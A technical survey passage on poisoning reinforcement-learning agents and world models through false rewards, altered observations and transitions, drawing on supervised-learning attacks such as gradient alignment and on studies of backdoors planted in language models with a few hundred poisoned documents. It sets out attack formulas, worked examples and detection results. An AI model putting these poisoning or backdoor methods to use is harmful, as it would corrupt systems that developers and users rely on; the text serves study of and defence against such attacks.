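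Each switch lowers the agent's true return by only 0.01, so near-ties are of little use to an attacker who wants the agent to perform poorly. They are useful to an attacker who cares which action the agent takes, such as the publisher in the news-site example, whose article may be almost as popular as its rival.

Close rankings appear to be common in trained networks. Tang and Berseth cite an earlier finding that one ordinary update changed the preferred action in about 10% of the states in the replay buffer. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) also lists the effect of noisy value estimates on action choice as a cause of instability. A few changed choices are therefore weak evidence of an attack, and an attacker may only need to change choices that were already close.

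#### Constant bonuses and the length of an episode

A constant bonus c is harmless in an endless task because it fits the formula of Ng and colleagues, with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state. If the episode ends after T steps, the cancellation is incomplete and the return rises by

c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

The total bonus over an episode grows in magnitude with the episode's length T, so a positive bonus favours long episodes and a negative one favours short ones. If every episode has the same length whatever the agent does, the bonus doesn't change the best policy.

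Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a small change to the rewards keeps an agent from its goal. The agent moves along a line of five states, receiving a reward of −0.1 for each move and 1 for reaching the goal at one end, where the episode stops. Suppose γ is 0.99, there is no time limit, and the attacker adds 0.2 to every reward. Each move now earns 0.1, so wandering forever has a discounted return of 10, far more than reaching the goal. Adding about 0.11 is enough to keep the agent away. Someone who saw only the false rewards would find no suspicious state or action, because every reward has changed by the same amount.

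Designers can cause the same problem by accident. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe an agent that should ride a bicycle to a destination and also earns a reward for staying balanced. The balancing rewards can add up to more than the reward for arriving, and if turning towards the destination risks a fall, the best policy may be to ride in circles.

### What clipping and normalisation can bound

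Reward clipping replaces any reward outside a range, say −R to R, with the nearest end of the range. An attacker who acts before the clipping can change what the learner receives by at most 2R per step. True returns computed from clipped rewards lie between −R/(1 − γ) and R/(1 − γ), or between −100 and 100 when R = 1 and γ = 0.99. A diverging network can still predict values outside these limits unless the system also restricts its outputs or targets.

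Clipping rewards does not limit the number of false rewards or stop an attacker from using believable ones. Tashman and Cherkaoui clip rewards to between −2 and 2 and consider an attacker who reverses the sign of the reward when the agent is doing well. If the attacker changes a reward from 1.5 to −1.5, the false reward is still within the range, so clipping has no effect on it. Partly for this reason, they add a statistical filter after the clipping. Clipping the temporal-difference error, or using a robust loss with a similar effect, limits each update instead of each reward, but repeated false rewards can still change the value estimate by a large amount.

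Clipping can also make a harmless change harmful. Suppose an attacker assigns potentials that rise by 1 on each of five steps around a loop and fall by 5 on the sixth, in a region with no true rewards. With γ close to 1, the added rewards are about +1 five times and −5 once, so they cancel. If the system clips rewards to between −1 and 1, the −5 becomes −1 and each lap earns +4. An agent could then learn to keep circling the loop, even though the same changes would not have affected its best policy without clipping.

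Reward normalisation, which divides each reward by a running estimate of the standard deviation, gives much weaker protection because a false reward also changes the estimate. Among n equally weighted rewards, one extreme value can be at most about √n standard deviations from the average, which is 100 when n is 10,000. The false reward also shrinks the clean rewards that follow. If 10,000 rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and one of them becomes 1,000, the standard deviation rises to about 10, and normalisation reduces later clean rewards to about a tenth of their former size. After another 90,000 clean rewards, they are still less than a third of that size.

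This shrinkage matters most for scale-sensitive agents, such as a SAC agent with a fixed weight on randomness, which then behaves more randomly. In other agents, it makes the critic's old predictions too large for the new rewards until the critic adjusts. Some implementations also subtract the average reward, which acts like a constant bonus or penalty at each step. An attacker who shifts the average can therefore push the agent toward longer or shorter episodes.

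If a system clips raw rewards before updating its running estimate of the standard deviation, one extreme false reward can raise that estimate only slightly. Some PPO implementations normalise first and clip afterwards. Clipping then limits the false reward itself, but the inflated estimate still shrinks the genuine rewards that follow.

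## Checking agents that also learn a model of their environment

Besides learning how valuable outcomes are, some agents learn a world model, which predicts what their actions will lead to. They use it to plan ahead or to practise on simulated experience. This gives a false reward another way to affect the policy. Once the model has learned to predict the false reward, it repeats that reward in simulated situations that the attacker did not tamper with.

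### A false reward in MuZero

MuZero plans with its world model before every move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its network, which has three parts. The first turns recent observations into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and outputs a value and a policy. The agent can apply the second part repeatedly to predict the results of a sequence of actions without taking them in the environment.

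A tree search explores many such sequences, using 50 simulations per search in Atari games and 800 in board games. It scores each path by adding the discounted predicted rewards to the discounted predicted value of the final state. The search visits promising actions more often, and the agent chooses its move according to these visit counts.

Training compares the network's outputs with three targets:

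- The reward target is the recorded reward.
- The value target in Atari is the discounted sum of the next ten recorded rewards, plus the search's discounted value estimate for the state after them.
- The policy target is the share of visits that the search gave to each action.

If an attacker adds Δ to one recorded reward, the reward target at that step is wrong by Δ. The value targets for the ten states leading up to it are wrong by between Δ and γ⁹Δ. The policy targets stored with that stretch of play are unaffected, because the search ran before the network had learned from the false reward. Later searches use the poisoned predictions, and the visit counts and value estimates from those searches become training targets too.

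Poisoned rewards can reverse the choice made by a one-step search on the news site. Suppose the site is choosing between the publisher's article and a rival for a reader in the town. The true click rates are 3% and 4%, and the value of the next state is 0.50 for both. As before, fake accounts supply 20% of the town's views and click only on the publisher's article. A reward output that has learned the average click rate predicts 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 = 0.224 for the publisher's article and 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032 for the rival. With γ = 0.99, the search adds 0.495 to each, so it picks the publisher's article.

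| Article | Clean predicted reward | Clean score | Poisoned predicted reward | Poisoned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's | 0.030 | 0.525 | 0.224 | 0.719 |
| Rival | 0.040 | 0.535 | 0.032 | 0.527 |

The predicted values of the next state stay correct, so the error in the predicted rewards alone reverses the choice. The search now gives most of its visits to the publisher's article, and training moves the policy output towards that article.

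A much smaller error could have had a similar effect, because MuZero rescales the scores in each search tree so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If the tree contains only two different scores, they become 0 and 1 whether the gap between them is 0.01 or 10. A large false penalty can also disrupt the choice between other actions. If a third article had a predicted reward of −100, rescaling would shrink a gap of 0.01 between the other two to about 0.0001. The search would then barely distinguish them and would mostly follow the policy output it started with.

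A variant called MuZero Reanalyze can spread the error to older data. It uses the latest network to repeat the search on old stretches of play, and uses the new results as policy targets in 80% of updates. If the network has learned a false reward, these searches can produce wrong policy targets for experience the agent collected before the attack began. Reanalysis does not correct the false rewards, because the recorded rewards stay in the reward and value targets.

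Replacing a poisoned reward output after training may not repair the agent. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that a fully trained MuZero played Atari well even when it chose moves from its policy output alone, so the policy had already learned much from the search. In board games, there may be no reward output to poison, because MuZero omits the reward loss and trains its value output on the final result. A falsified result then enters through the value target.

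### A false reward in Dreamer

Dreamer trains inside its world model. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced the third version, DreamerV3. *DiffDreamer* (2026), a paper on drone control, still treats it as representative of the approach. DreamerV3's world model compresses each observation into an internal state. From this state, it learns to predict the reward, the next internal state and whether the episode continues, and to reconstruct the original observation.

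The policy network, called the actor, and the critic learn from simulated sequences called imagined trajectories. Each one starts from a state in the replay buffer. For 16 steps, the actor chooses actions and the world model predicts the results. The critic's value then replaces all later rewards. In the real environment, the actor chooses actions directly from the internal state, without search.

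A false reward therefore affects the actor mainly through the reward predictor. The critic also trains on recorded rewards, but this part of its loss has a weight of 0.3, compared with 1 for the imagined part. Once the predictor has learned the false reward, the actor can practise collecting it without repeating the action in the real environment. The actor cannot discover the error through more of this practice, because every imagined reward comes from the same predictor. Correcting the predictor takes clean rewards from the real environment.

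MuZero and Dreamer react very differently to rare, extreme rewards. Suppose that 1% of the records for some state and action show a reward of 10,000 and the rest show 0. MuZero's Atari version compresses rewards with a function close to a square root, averages the compressed values and then reverses the compression, so a well-trained reward output would predict about 3.4. Dreamer averages on the original scale and would predict 100. But if the attacker falsifies every record, both agents learn the full 10,000.

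Dreamer also limits how much an outlier affects the rest of a batch. It divides the actor's advantages by the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the imagined returns, or by 1 if that range is less than 1. A false reward that affects only 1% of the returns barely changes this range, whereas one outlier greatly inflated the standard deviation in the earlier PPO example. But the outlier's own advantage remains very large. If the range is 10, a false reward of 1,000 still adds 100 to that advantage.

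### Separating three effects

A false reward can change these agents in three ways:

1. The reward output learns to predict the wrong reward.
2. The error changes internal features that other outputs share.
3. The misled agent visits different states and collects different data.

A reward edit leaves the recorded state, action and next state unchanged, so it does not directly mislabel the transition. Dreamer's dynamics loss compares the predicted next internal state with the one its encoder computes from the actual next observation, without using the reward. An edited reward can still affect this loss indirectly, because Dreamer also trains the encoder to reduce errors in predicted rewards.

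This indirect effect is probably weaker in Dreamer than in MuZero. Hafner and colleagues blocked different training signals from shaping Dreamer's features and found that its performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct observations, which does not use rewards. MuZero does not learn to reconstruct observations, and its hidden state need not match the environment's real state. Its features are trained only to predict rewards, values and policies, and in Atari all of these targets depend on recorded rewards. False rewards could therefore change its internal dynamics even when every recorded transition is correct. The experiments behind this comparison used clean data, so they do not measure how much an attack would change the features.

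The third effect can make a world model worse at predicting states even if its features are sound. An agent that learns to avoid part of its environment stops collecting data there, so the model's predictions for that part may become outdated or stay poor.

A developer can separate the effects with a series of training runs:

| Effect | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Wrong predicted reward | Train only the reward output on clean and false rewards, with the rest of the network frozen |
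| Changed features | Train the whole network on two copies of the same recorded data, one with false rewards, and compare its other predictions |
| Changed data | Let both agents collect their own data, and measure how much the difference grows |

For Dreamer, the second comparison can use the error in predicted next states. MuZero's hidden states have no true states to be compared with, so the developer has to compare its predicted rewards and values with trusted ones at increasing depths. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends similar checks for a MuZero agent that predicts rewards well but plans badly. It attributes this pattern to internal dynamics that are not useful for deeper search, so the pattern alone is not evidence of poisoning.

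### Experiments on poisoned world models

There appears to be no published test that alters only the environment's rewards while training a MuZero-type agent or Dreamer. Xu and colleagues tested DQN, PPO, SAC and similar algorithms. The way MuZero and Dreamer train shows how a false reward would pass through them, but the amount of corruption needed to mislead them is unknown.

The closest test of a poisoned reward predictor is in *TrojanWorld* (2026), which studies backdoors in DreamerV3 and two other agents. One of its comparison attacks trains the reward output to predict a high reward for a target action whenever a trigger is present, while keeping the actor, the part that chooses actions, frozen. Dreamer's actor does not use the reward output when it acts, so this attack can affect a frozen actor only by changing the features it receives. Poisoning the environment's rewards during training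 would also change the actor itself.

*When the World Lies* (2026) trains a new actor inside a poisoned Dreamer model for a simulated walking robot. In the full attack, the trigger image makes the encoder produce a chosen internal state, and actions other than the target lead to low predicted value. The new actor took the target action at every step with the trigger present. When the researchers removed the low-value outcomes, the attack failed because the imagined returns no longer favoured the target action. A false reward predictor could create a similar difference in returns. But the attack also failed without the altered encoder, so these results are not evidence that false rewards alone would be enough.

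#### Poisoned images and hidden triggers

Two studies from June 2026 poisoned the data that world models receive without altering recorded rewards. In *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*, Rathbun, Agha and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who supplies robot recordings and can change only the video frames. The customer uses a world model as a simulator to train a robot policy. The attacker knows the world model and can compute its gradients.

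In one experiment, PPO policies trained on a simple navigation task inside DINO-WM, a world model that predicts image features. The attack altered 5% of the starting states so that the model's predictions broke down unless the agent took a target action. Across five training runs, the poisoned policies chose the target action much more often than clean policies when the trigger was in view. Without the trigger, they performed as well as the clean ones.

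This test used the genuine reward function but applied it to states that the world model predicted. Corrupted predictions could therefore produce misleading rewards even though the reward function was unchanged. This makes the world model part of the reward channel, but the test involved altered observations, so its result is not direct evidence about attacks that alter only rewards.

The attack was harder against r2Dreamer, a Dreamer-type model. Even when the researchers gave it an image of pure noise, it produced a believable sequence of states. Their original attack moved it to a different valid state, which was as likely to be better for the agent as worse. They therefore used r2Dreamer's own critic to steer other actions towards low-value states, and altered 25% of the data, a rate they call very high.

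| Task | Policy | Distance from target action when triggered | Return in the real simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swing-up | Clean | 0.49 | 166 |
| Cartpole swing-up | Poisoned | 0.08 | 256 |
| Reacher | Clean | 1.41 | 626 |
| Reacher | Poisoned | 0.51 | 629 |

The figures are averages over five runs. The poisoned policies moved closer to the target action without losing return, so an ordinary performance test would have missed the backdoor.

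Rathbun and colleagues also tested safety filters on Cosmos-Predict 2.5, Nvidia's video world model, against a different attack, which makes the model generate videos of dangerous robot behaviour. The filters did not catch the attack and also let through a direct request to pick up a handgun.

#### Poisoned transitions and attempts to detect them

In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) altered recorded next states but left the states, actions and rewards unchanged. They mainly attacked TD-MPC2, an agent that plans by simulating 512 short action sequences. Its model was trained on a million clean transitions and then on 5,000 new ones, of which the attacker could alter 10%. In the main tests, the attacker knew the model's design, weights and training loss.

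The attacker first searches for a world model that stays close to the real dynamics but leads the planner to low returns. The attacker then chooses false next states that push ordinary training towards that model, while keeping the changes close in size to the clean model's normal prediction errors.

Average returns fell by 4% to 25% across all 12 tasks. For example, the return fell from 637 to 478 for a running dog and from 838 to 806 for a running cheetah. A version of the attack that aimed at a randomly distorted model did less damage on ten of the tasks. It did slightly more damage on a cube-stacking task, and on a robot pushing task it lowered the return by 308, compared with 143 for the main attack. With DINO-WM, altering 15% of the data reduced the success rate on a different pushing task from 92% to 77%.

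Adding clean data weakened the attack but didn't stop it. In a noisier test on humanoid walking, the researchers kept 500 altered transitions and increased the dataset from 5,000 to 25,000, which reduced the altered share from 10% to 2%. The average return rose from 521 to 679, compared with 866 for the clean model.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether a defender could find the altered data before training. Their detector, which uses a method called CUSUM, keeps a running total of how far the recorded next states differ from a clean model's predictions. On the robot pushing task, it caught 40% of trajectories altered by an aggressive version of the attack and falsely flagged 6% of clean ones. It caught only 8% of trajectories altered by the stealthier version used in the main tests, at the same false-alarm rate. A two-dimensional plot of the altered states for humanoid walking also showed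 no obvious outliers.

Discarding suspicious data during training made performance worse. A filter called TRIM removed the transitions with the largest prediction errors. In one humanoid test, the average return was 521 without the filter and 183 with it, though results varied widely between episodes. The researchers suspect that the altered data caused the filter to discard clean transitions.

Testing the model after training gave clearer signs on some tasks. The model's relative error in predicting real next states rose from 8.0% to 17.1% on the robot pushing task, but only from 5.2% to 6.4% on the running dog task. A developer could run this test on trusted data before deploying the model, although a small rise would be hard to distinguish from ordinary error.

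None of these tests would directly detect altered rewards, because they all examine states. The equivalent test for rewards compares each recorded reward with the prediction of a reward model trained on trusted data. An attacker could evade this test by keeping each change within that model's normal error, so recomputing the rewards from the raw logs is a stronger check when those logs are trustworthy.

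## Which poisoning methods from supervised learning carry over

Most data-poisoning methods come from supervised learning, where the training set is a fixed list of labeled examples. A reward resembles a label, so an attacker who can alter only rewards can use some of these methods. Other methods depend on altering the inputs or on a dataset that stays the same throughout training.

### Attacks on supervised learners

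Poisoning attacks on supervised learners have two main aims. An availability attack lowers a model's overall accuracy, while an integrity attack makes the model fail only on cases the attacker has chosen. These aims match two goals of reward poisoning, poor overall performance and a partial target policy. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) expresses both aims in one formula, in which the attacker maximises the model's error on a set of data points. The set represents ordinary data for an availability attack and contains only a few chosen cases for an integrity attack.

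In label flipping, the attacker changes labels and leaves the inputs alone. The 2020 survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* describes a 2011 study that did this to support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes by the widest possible margin. In *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022) look for the set of at most L label flips that does the most damage. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so they use approximate methods, such as treating the labels as continuous numbers and following the gradient.

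*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) describes an attack that starts with a mislabeled copy of a data point, then moves it in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. In tests on pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 training images, one such point raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The wrong label alone did much less damage. In reinforcement learning, an attacker who controls only rewards can imitate the wrong label but can't move the point.

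Changing a reward is more like changing a numerical label than a class label. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) extended poisoning to regression, where the model predicts a number. For labels between 0 and 1, one version of the attack first replaces a label y with 1 − y, then optimises the input and the label together. The nearest equivalent for rewards is to reverse their sign, but this is a weak test of a training run because it doesn't use the attacker's freedom to choose the new values.

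#### Two-level optimisation and gradient alignment

Many of these attacks solve a two-level, or bilevel, optimisation problem. The victim trains on altered data and obtains weights θ, and the attacker looks for the alteration Δ that leads to the most useful θ:

choose Δ to minimise L_attack(θ(Δ)), where θ(Δ) minimises L_train on the altered data

The difficulty is that θ depends on Δ through an entire training run. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) lists several approximations for neural networks, including MetaPoison, which calculates the effect of Δ over a few training steps. Even so, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Witches' Brew* that one MetaPoison attack takes as much computation as 8,893 passes over the training data. Researchers are still working on better solutions even for much simpler models, as in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on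 Logistic Regression* (2026).

Geiping and colleagues made the problem much cheaper with gradient alignment. Suppose an attacker wants a model to classify one particular photograph of an otter as a dog. Using a trained copy of the model, the attacker computes u, the gradient that would teach this mistake. The attacker then makes small changes to the pixels of some dog photographs, which keep their correct labels, until training on them produces a gradient v in a similar direction. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two:

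cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A value of 1 means that the gradients point the same way. If the full training gradient has a positive cosine with u and the step is small enough, the step also moves the network towards the mistake the attacker wants. The attacker optimises the images for only one set of weights, so success depends on whether the gradients stay aligned as the weights change.

The method worked on ImageNet, a dataset of over a million photographs. Changing 0.05% of the images, with each pixel value moved by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, caused the chosen mistake in 80% of trials on a standard network. Preparing the attack took less than four hours on a graphics processor, compared with an estimated 500 days for MetaPoison.

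Transfer to other networks was less reliable. Geiping and colleagues used a ResNet-18 network to alter images from CIFAR-10, a smaller image dataset. The attack succeeded in 45% of trials against new networks of the same design, 36% against a second design and 8% against a third. Using all three designs at once to alter the images raised the lowest figure to 35%.

#### Triggers, and how the amount of poison scales

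To install a backdoor in an image classifier, an attacker usually adds a trigger pattern to some training images and gives them all the same false label. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) showed in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* that changing the labels alone could be enough. They changed 2% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and left every image clean. The trained model then gave the attacker's label to 99.4% of images containing the trigger, and its accuracy on clean images fell by 1.8%.

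*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) explains how this attack, called FLIP, chooses the labels. The attacker first trains models on a copy of the data with the trigger added in the usual way, and records how their weights change. The attacker then looks for labels that make training on the clean images change the weights in the same way. These labels are initially mixtures of several classes, and the attacker converts them into single-class labels at the end.

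Studies of large language models have also changed estimates of how much poisoned data a backdoor needs. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, using poisoned documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest, 250 documents amounted to 0.00016% of the training text. In fine-tuning, when developers train an existing model further, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. In a separate test with a trigger that switched the model's language, later training on clean data weakened the backdoor.

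Overall damage follows a different rule. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that the loss of quality on clean text grew roughly as a power of the poisoned share of the data, with an exponent that changed with model size and training length. The two results are compatible because clean text directly counteracts poison that affects ordinary text but does little to correct what the model learns about the trigger, which clean text almost never contains.

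The same may be true of rewards, since rare states have far fewer clean rewards to dilute false ones than common states do. A fixed number of false rewards might be enough for an attack in a rare state, however large the dataset is. Neither study altered rewards, so this remains a hypothesis.

### How a changed reward alters the gradient

The reward is part of the critic's regression label. While the target network stays fixed, a DQN-style critic is doing ordinary regression with a squared loss, and a false reward is a false label. If the attacker adds Δᵢ to the reward of a stored step i, whose temporal-difference error is δᵢ and whose prediction Q(sᵢ,aᵢ) has gradient gᵢ, the weights move by

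η(δᵢ + Δᵢ)gᵢ

Since δᵢ + Δᵢ is a single number, the attacker can rescale or reverse this step but cannot make it move the weights along a different line. Setting Δᵢ = δᵢ doubles the step, Δᵢ = −δᵢ cancels it, and Δᵢ = −2δᵢ reverses it. To get a step along a different line from the same sample, the attacker would have to change the state or the action.

A false class label gives an attacker more choice than a false reward does. An image classifier has one output score for each class. Changing an image's label from otter to dog makes training raise the dog score instead of the otter score, so each possible false label pushes the weights in a different direction. DQN has one output for each action, but a training step directly adjusts only the output for the action taken. A false reward affects the other outputs only through the weights they share.

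#### Two samples and two weights

A batch gives the attacker more freedom, because the samples' gradients can combine into directions that none of them has alone. Take states A and B from the earlier linear example, with gradients (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Suppose that both have a clean error of zero, and leave out the learning rate and the averaging over the batch. The attacker wants to raise the second weight by 1 without changing the first, which means finding two reward changes that satisfy

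Δ_A(1, 0) + Δ_B(0.8, 0.6) = (0, 1)

The solution is Δ_A = −1.33 and Δ_B = +1.67. The false penalty at A cancels the unwanted part of the false bonus at B. State C, with features (0.6, 0.8), then gains 0.8 in value although the batch contains no data from C.

| Situation | Change at A | Change at B | Movement of the two weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both samples, no limit on changes | −1.33 | +1.67 | (0, 1) |
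| Both samples, each change at most 1 | −0.8 | +1 | (0, 0.6) |
| Only A in the batch | any amount x | none | (x, 0) |
| Both samples, but B's gradient is (0.995, 0.1) | −9.95 | +10 | (0, 1) |

If the batch contains only A, the attacker cannot change the second weight by changing rewards. If the two gradients are almost parallel, as in the last row, the attacker needs very large reward changes that nearly cancel. In general, the attacker can produce any weighted sum of the visited samples' gradients, within the limit on each reward. A batch of 32 samples gives at most 32 independent directions, even if the network has millions of weights, although later batches add others.

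The effect on predictions is easier to interpret. According to the kernel formula given earlier, the attacker can set the predictions for all visited state-action pairs to any values if the kernel matrix is invertible and training on the batch continues long enough. The attacker has only weak control over predictions for the remaining pairs, which depend on how the network generalises.

Gradient alignment is simpler with rewards than with pixels. The attacker looks for the weighted sum of fixed sample gradients that is closest to a desired gradient, which is an ordinary least-squares problem. If the batch contains only A and the attacker wants to move the weights in B's direction, the best possible cosine similarity to the desired gradient is 0.8. If the attacker wants to move only the second weight, no choice of reward gives a positive cosine similarity.

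*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) describes a similar structure in a method for training language models on pairs of answers, each labelled to show which answer a person preferred. For a simplified policy built on fixed features, reversing a label always shifts the training gradient by the same vector, whatever the current weights are. The attacker therefore has to find a set of labels to reverse whose vectors add up to a chosen total. This is NP-hard in general because each label is either reversed or left alone. In a linear critic, changing a reward by Δ also shifts the gradient by a fixed vector, but the attacker can choose any size for Δ, so the calculation is easier than it is for reversing preferences.

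This description is exact for the gradient of a squared loss. Optimisers such as Adam rescale each weight's update separately, so the step can point in a different direction from the gradient.

### When the learner creates its own data

The comparison with regression holds for one update with fixed targets. Over a whole training run, reinforcement learning differs from it in several ways.

Bootstrapping lets false rewards affect the values of earlier states, but it also makes the result harder to plan, because the training targets change while the attacker is trying to steer the weights towards a particular point. The argument behind gradient alignment still applies to each small step, since it needs only a positive cosine between the actual step and the attacker's desired one. But false rewards that give a high cosine at one step may give a low one after the target network changes.

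In reinforcement learning, the training data also depend on the policy. Someone who poisons a set of photographs for supervised learning knows that the model will train on them, but a false reward can change an agent's policy so that it avoids the samples the attacker was counting on.

In *Execute Order 66* (Foley, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022), the attacker has to make new poison for the agent's current weights throughout training because PPO discards old samples. This requires continuing access to the run, whereas someone who poisons a dataset needs no further access once the poisoning is done.

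Exploration determines which actions an attacker can reward. If an agent with 18 possible actions takes a random action 10% of the time, it will try each action it doesn't currently prefer in a given state about once in 180 visits. An attacker who wants to promote one of those actions by rewarding it has to wait until the agent tries it. The attacker can instead punish the actions the agent takes more often until it switches, but this requires many more changes and may make the agent switch to some other action first.

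### Poisoning a fixed dataset

Offline reinforcement learning removes most of these differences because the agent's choices do not change the data. Two-level optimisation therefore carries over most directly to this setting.

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, studied an attacker who can alter any reward in a dataset but nothing else. Their first victim keeps its estimates in a table. It estimates the reward R̂(s,a) by averaging the recorded rewards for each state and action, and estimates the probability P̂(s′|s,a) of each next state from the recorded transitions. It then works out the best policy for this estimated environment. The attacker wants that policy to be π†, with the smallest possible change from the original rewards r⁰ to the false rewards r:

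minimise ‖r − r⁰‖, subject to

1. R̂(s,a) = the average false reward recorded for s and a
2. Q(s,a) = R̂(s,a) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s,a) Q(s′,π†(s′))
3. Q(s,π†(s)) ≥ Q(s,a) + ε for every state s and every other action a

The third condition makes the target action better than every rival by a margin ε. Normally, the second condition would contain the value of the best next action, which is awkward to optimise. Here the third condition guarantees that the best next action is π†(s′). The transition estimates don't depend on the rewards, so they are constants. The two-level problem therefore becomes a single convex problem, which standard software can solve optimally.

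The first example in the paper has two states and two actions, "stay" and "move". Staying earns 1, moving earns 0 and γ is 0.9. The dataset contains each action once in each state, and the attacker wants the agent to always move, with a margin of 1.

| Action, in either state | Clean reward | False reward | Clean Q | Poisoned Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Move | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |

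The best attack swaps the two rewards. It changes four numbers by 1 each, so its size (the square root of the sum of squared changes) is 2.

Ma and colleagues prove that the attacker can always find false rewards that produce the target policy if every state-action pair appears in the data. One solution gives each target action a reward of (1 − γ)ε and every other action −γε. In the two-state example, these rewards would be 0.1 for moving and −0.9 for staying. This works but changes the rewards by about 2.7, more than the swap does.

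They also prove lower and upper limits on the size of the smallest successful attack. Let D be the largest gap by which any rival action beats the target action on the clean data, plus the margin ε. When size is measured as the largest change to any one reward, the smallest attack lies between ½(1 − γ)D and ½(1 + γ)D. In the example, D is 2, so the limits are 0.1 and 1.9, and the actual largest change is 1. Attackers and defenders can both estimate these limits from the clean data before an attack is designed.

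In tests, the necessary changes were often small compared with the rewards already in the data. By the square-root measure, the changes in one attack on an agent in a maze came to 2.64, compared with 21.61 for the original rewards. The attack mostly raised rewards along the attacker's preferred path and lowered them along the agent's original path. In another maze, the figures were 0.38 and 11.09. For a simulated vehicle with 400 recorded steps, they were 0.73 and 112.94, and the vehicle learned to drive to the attacker's chosen destination.

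#### What changes without a table

The guarantee that every target policy is achievable depends on the table, which can give each state and action any value. The vehicle's controller could only set the force as a linear function of the vehicle's position and speed, so Ma and colleagues had to pick a target policy that would be optimal for some cost function of the form the controller could learn.

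A linear critic has a similar restriction. Suppose a recommender scores three articles by multiplying one learned weight by a single feature, with values 0, 0.5 and 1. The third article ranks first if the weight is positive, and the first does if it is negative. No reward can make the middle article rank first. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues developed a general test for this kind of geometric restriction in environments whose rewards and transitions are linear in a set of features. The test finds the largest margin by which the target actions could outscore the other actions while the rewards for the target actions stay unchanged. If the margin is positive, an attack can succeed with a total change to the rewards that grows more slowly than the length of training.

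They applied the test to features that a neural network had learned on three simulated control tasks. The attack produced the target behaviour in 97–100% of the cases that the test classed as vulnerable, and failed to do so in 88–93% of those it classed as robust. The same task could fall into either class depending on which features the network learned, so a developer can't assume that a task is safe just because one training run resisted an attack.

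Deep offline learners have no equivalent of Ma and colleagues' convex problem, because the relation between the rewards and the final network is too complicated. *COPA* (2022) called it an open problem to poison an offline dataset without knowing the learning algorithm. More recent attacks use gradients to approximate the solution. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested poisoned data on CQL, an offline algorithm, as it learned to control a simulated walking robot. In one setting, the agent trained on clean data scored 3,718. Random noise reduced the score to 3,152, and changing randomly chosen samples in the direction of the attacker's gradient reduced it to 2,129. Spreading the perturbation budget across the whole dataset to do the most damage reduced it to 681.

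### Gradient alignment against a PPO agent

Foley and colleagues applied gradient alignment to reinforcement learning by attacking PPO agents as they learned to play the Atari games Breakout and Seaquest. Their attacker knew the agent's current weights and could alter some of the images it trained on, but not its rewards or actions. The attacker chose a target state and an action for the agent to take there. The attack loss measured how far the agent's probability of taking that action in the target state was from 100%. At each stage of training, the attacker adjusted the pixels in the images it could alter so that the training gradient pointed in the direction that reduced this loss.

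Breakout was the easier test. In the target state, clean agents chose each of the four actions about equally often, so the choice there probably mattered little. Changing pixel values by at most 1 out of 255 was enough to make agents choose any one of the four, without lowering their average score.

Seaquest has 18 actions, and the choice of action in the target state mattered more. Clean agents moved up and right while firing 71.92% of the time, and moved left only 0.10% of the time. Foley and colleagues altered 25% of the training data and averaged each result over 10 agents. Clean agents scored 1,696 on average.

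| Action the attacker wanted | Chosen with changes up to 1 | Game score | Chosen with changes up to 8 | Game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 77% | 1,126 | 93% | 948 |
| Down | 30% | 951 | 66% | 858 |
| Up-right | 76% | 1,979 | 88% | 2,139 |
| Down-left | 79% | 927 | 85% | 842 |

With the larger changes, the agents usually chose the attacker's action, but three of the four attacks reduced the score by 44% to 50%, a loss that an ordinary performance test could reveal. The score rose in the fourth attack, where the attacker's action was up-right, which is close to what clean agents already did. The attacks also needed far more data than Geiping and colleagues' attack on ImageNet, which worked with less than 0.1% of the images.

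A second set of tests used a watermark of vertical lines, covering a quarter of the screen, as a trigger. In Breakout, the attacker altered 5% of the data by at most 8 per pixel. The agents chose the attacker's action in 97% to 99.5% of 1,024 states with the watermark. Without it, their average scores were between 192 and 236, and Foley and colleagues describe the loss of score as minor. The watermark also worked in Seaquest, but the agents lost more points when the attacker's action differed more from their usual one.

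The attack failed when the attacker did not have the victim's weights. Foley and colleagues prepared altered images on one Breakout agent and used them to train another. Even with 100% of the data altered, the second agent never chose the intended action. For example, when the attacker wanted it to move left, it moved right every time. The researchers suspect that the two agents started with different weights and were at different stages of learning. They suggest preparing the attack on many agents at once, as Geiping and colleagues did with image classifiers, but did not test this.

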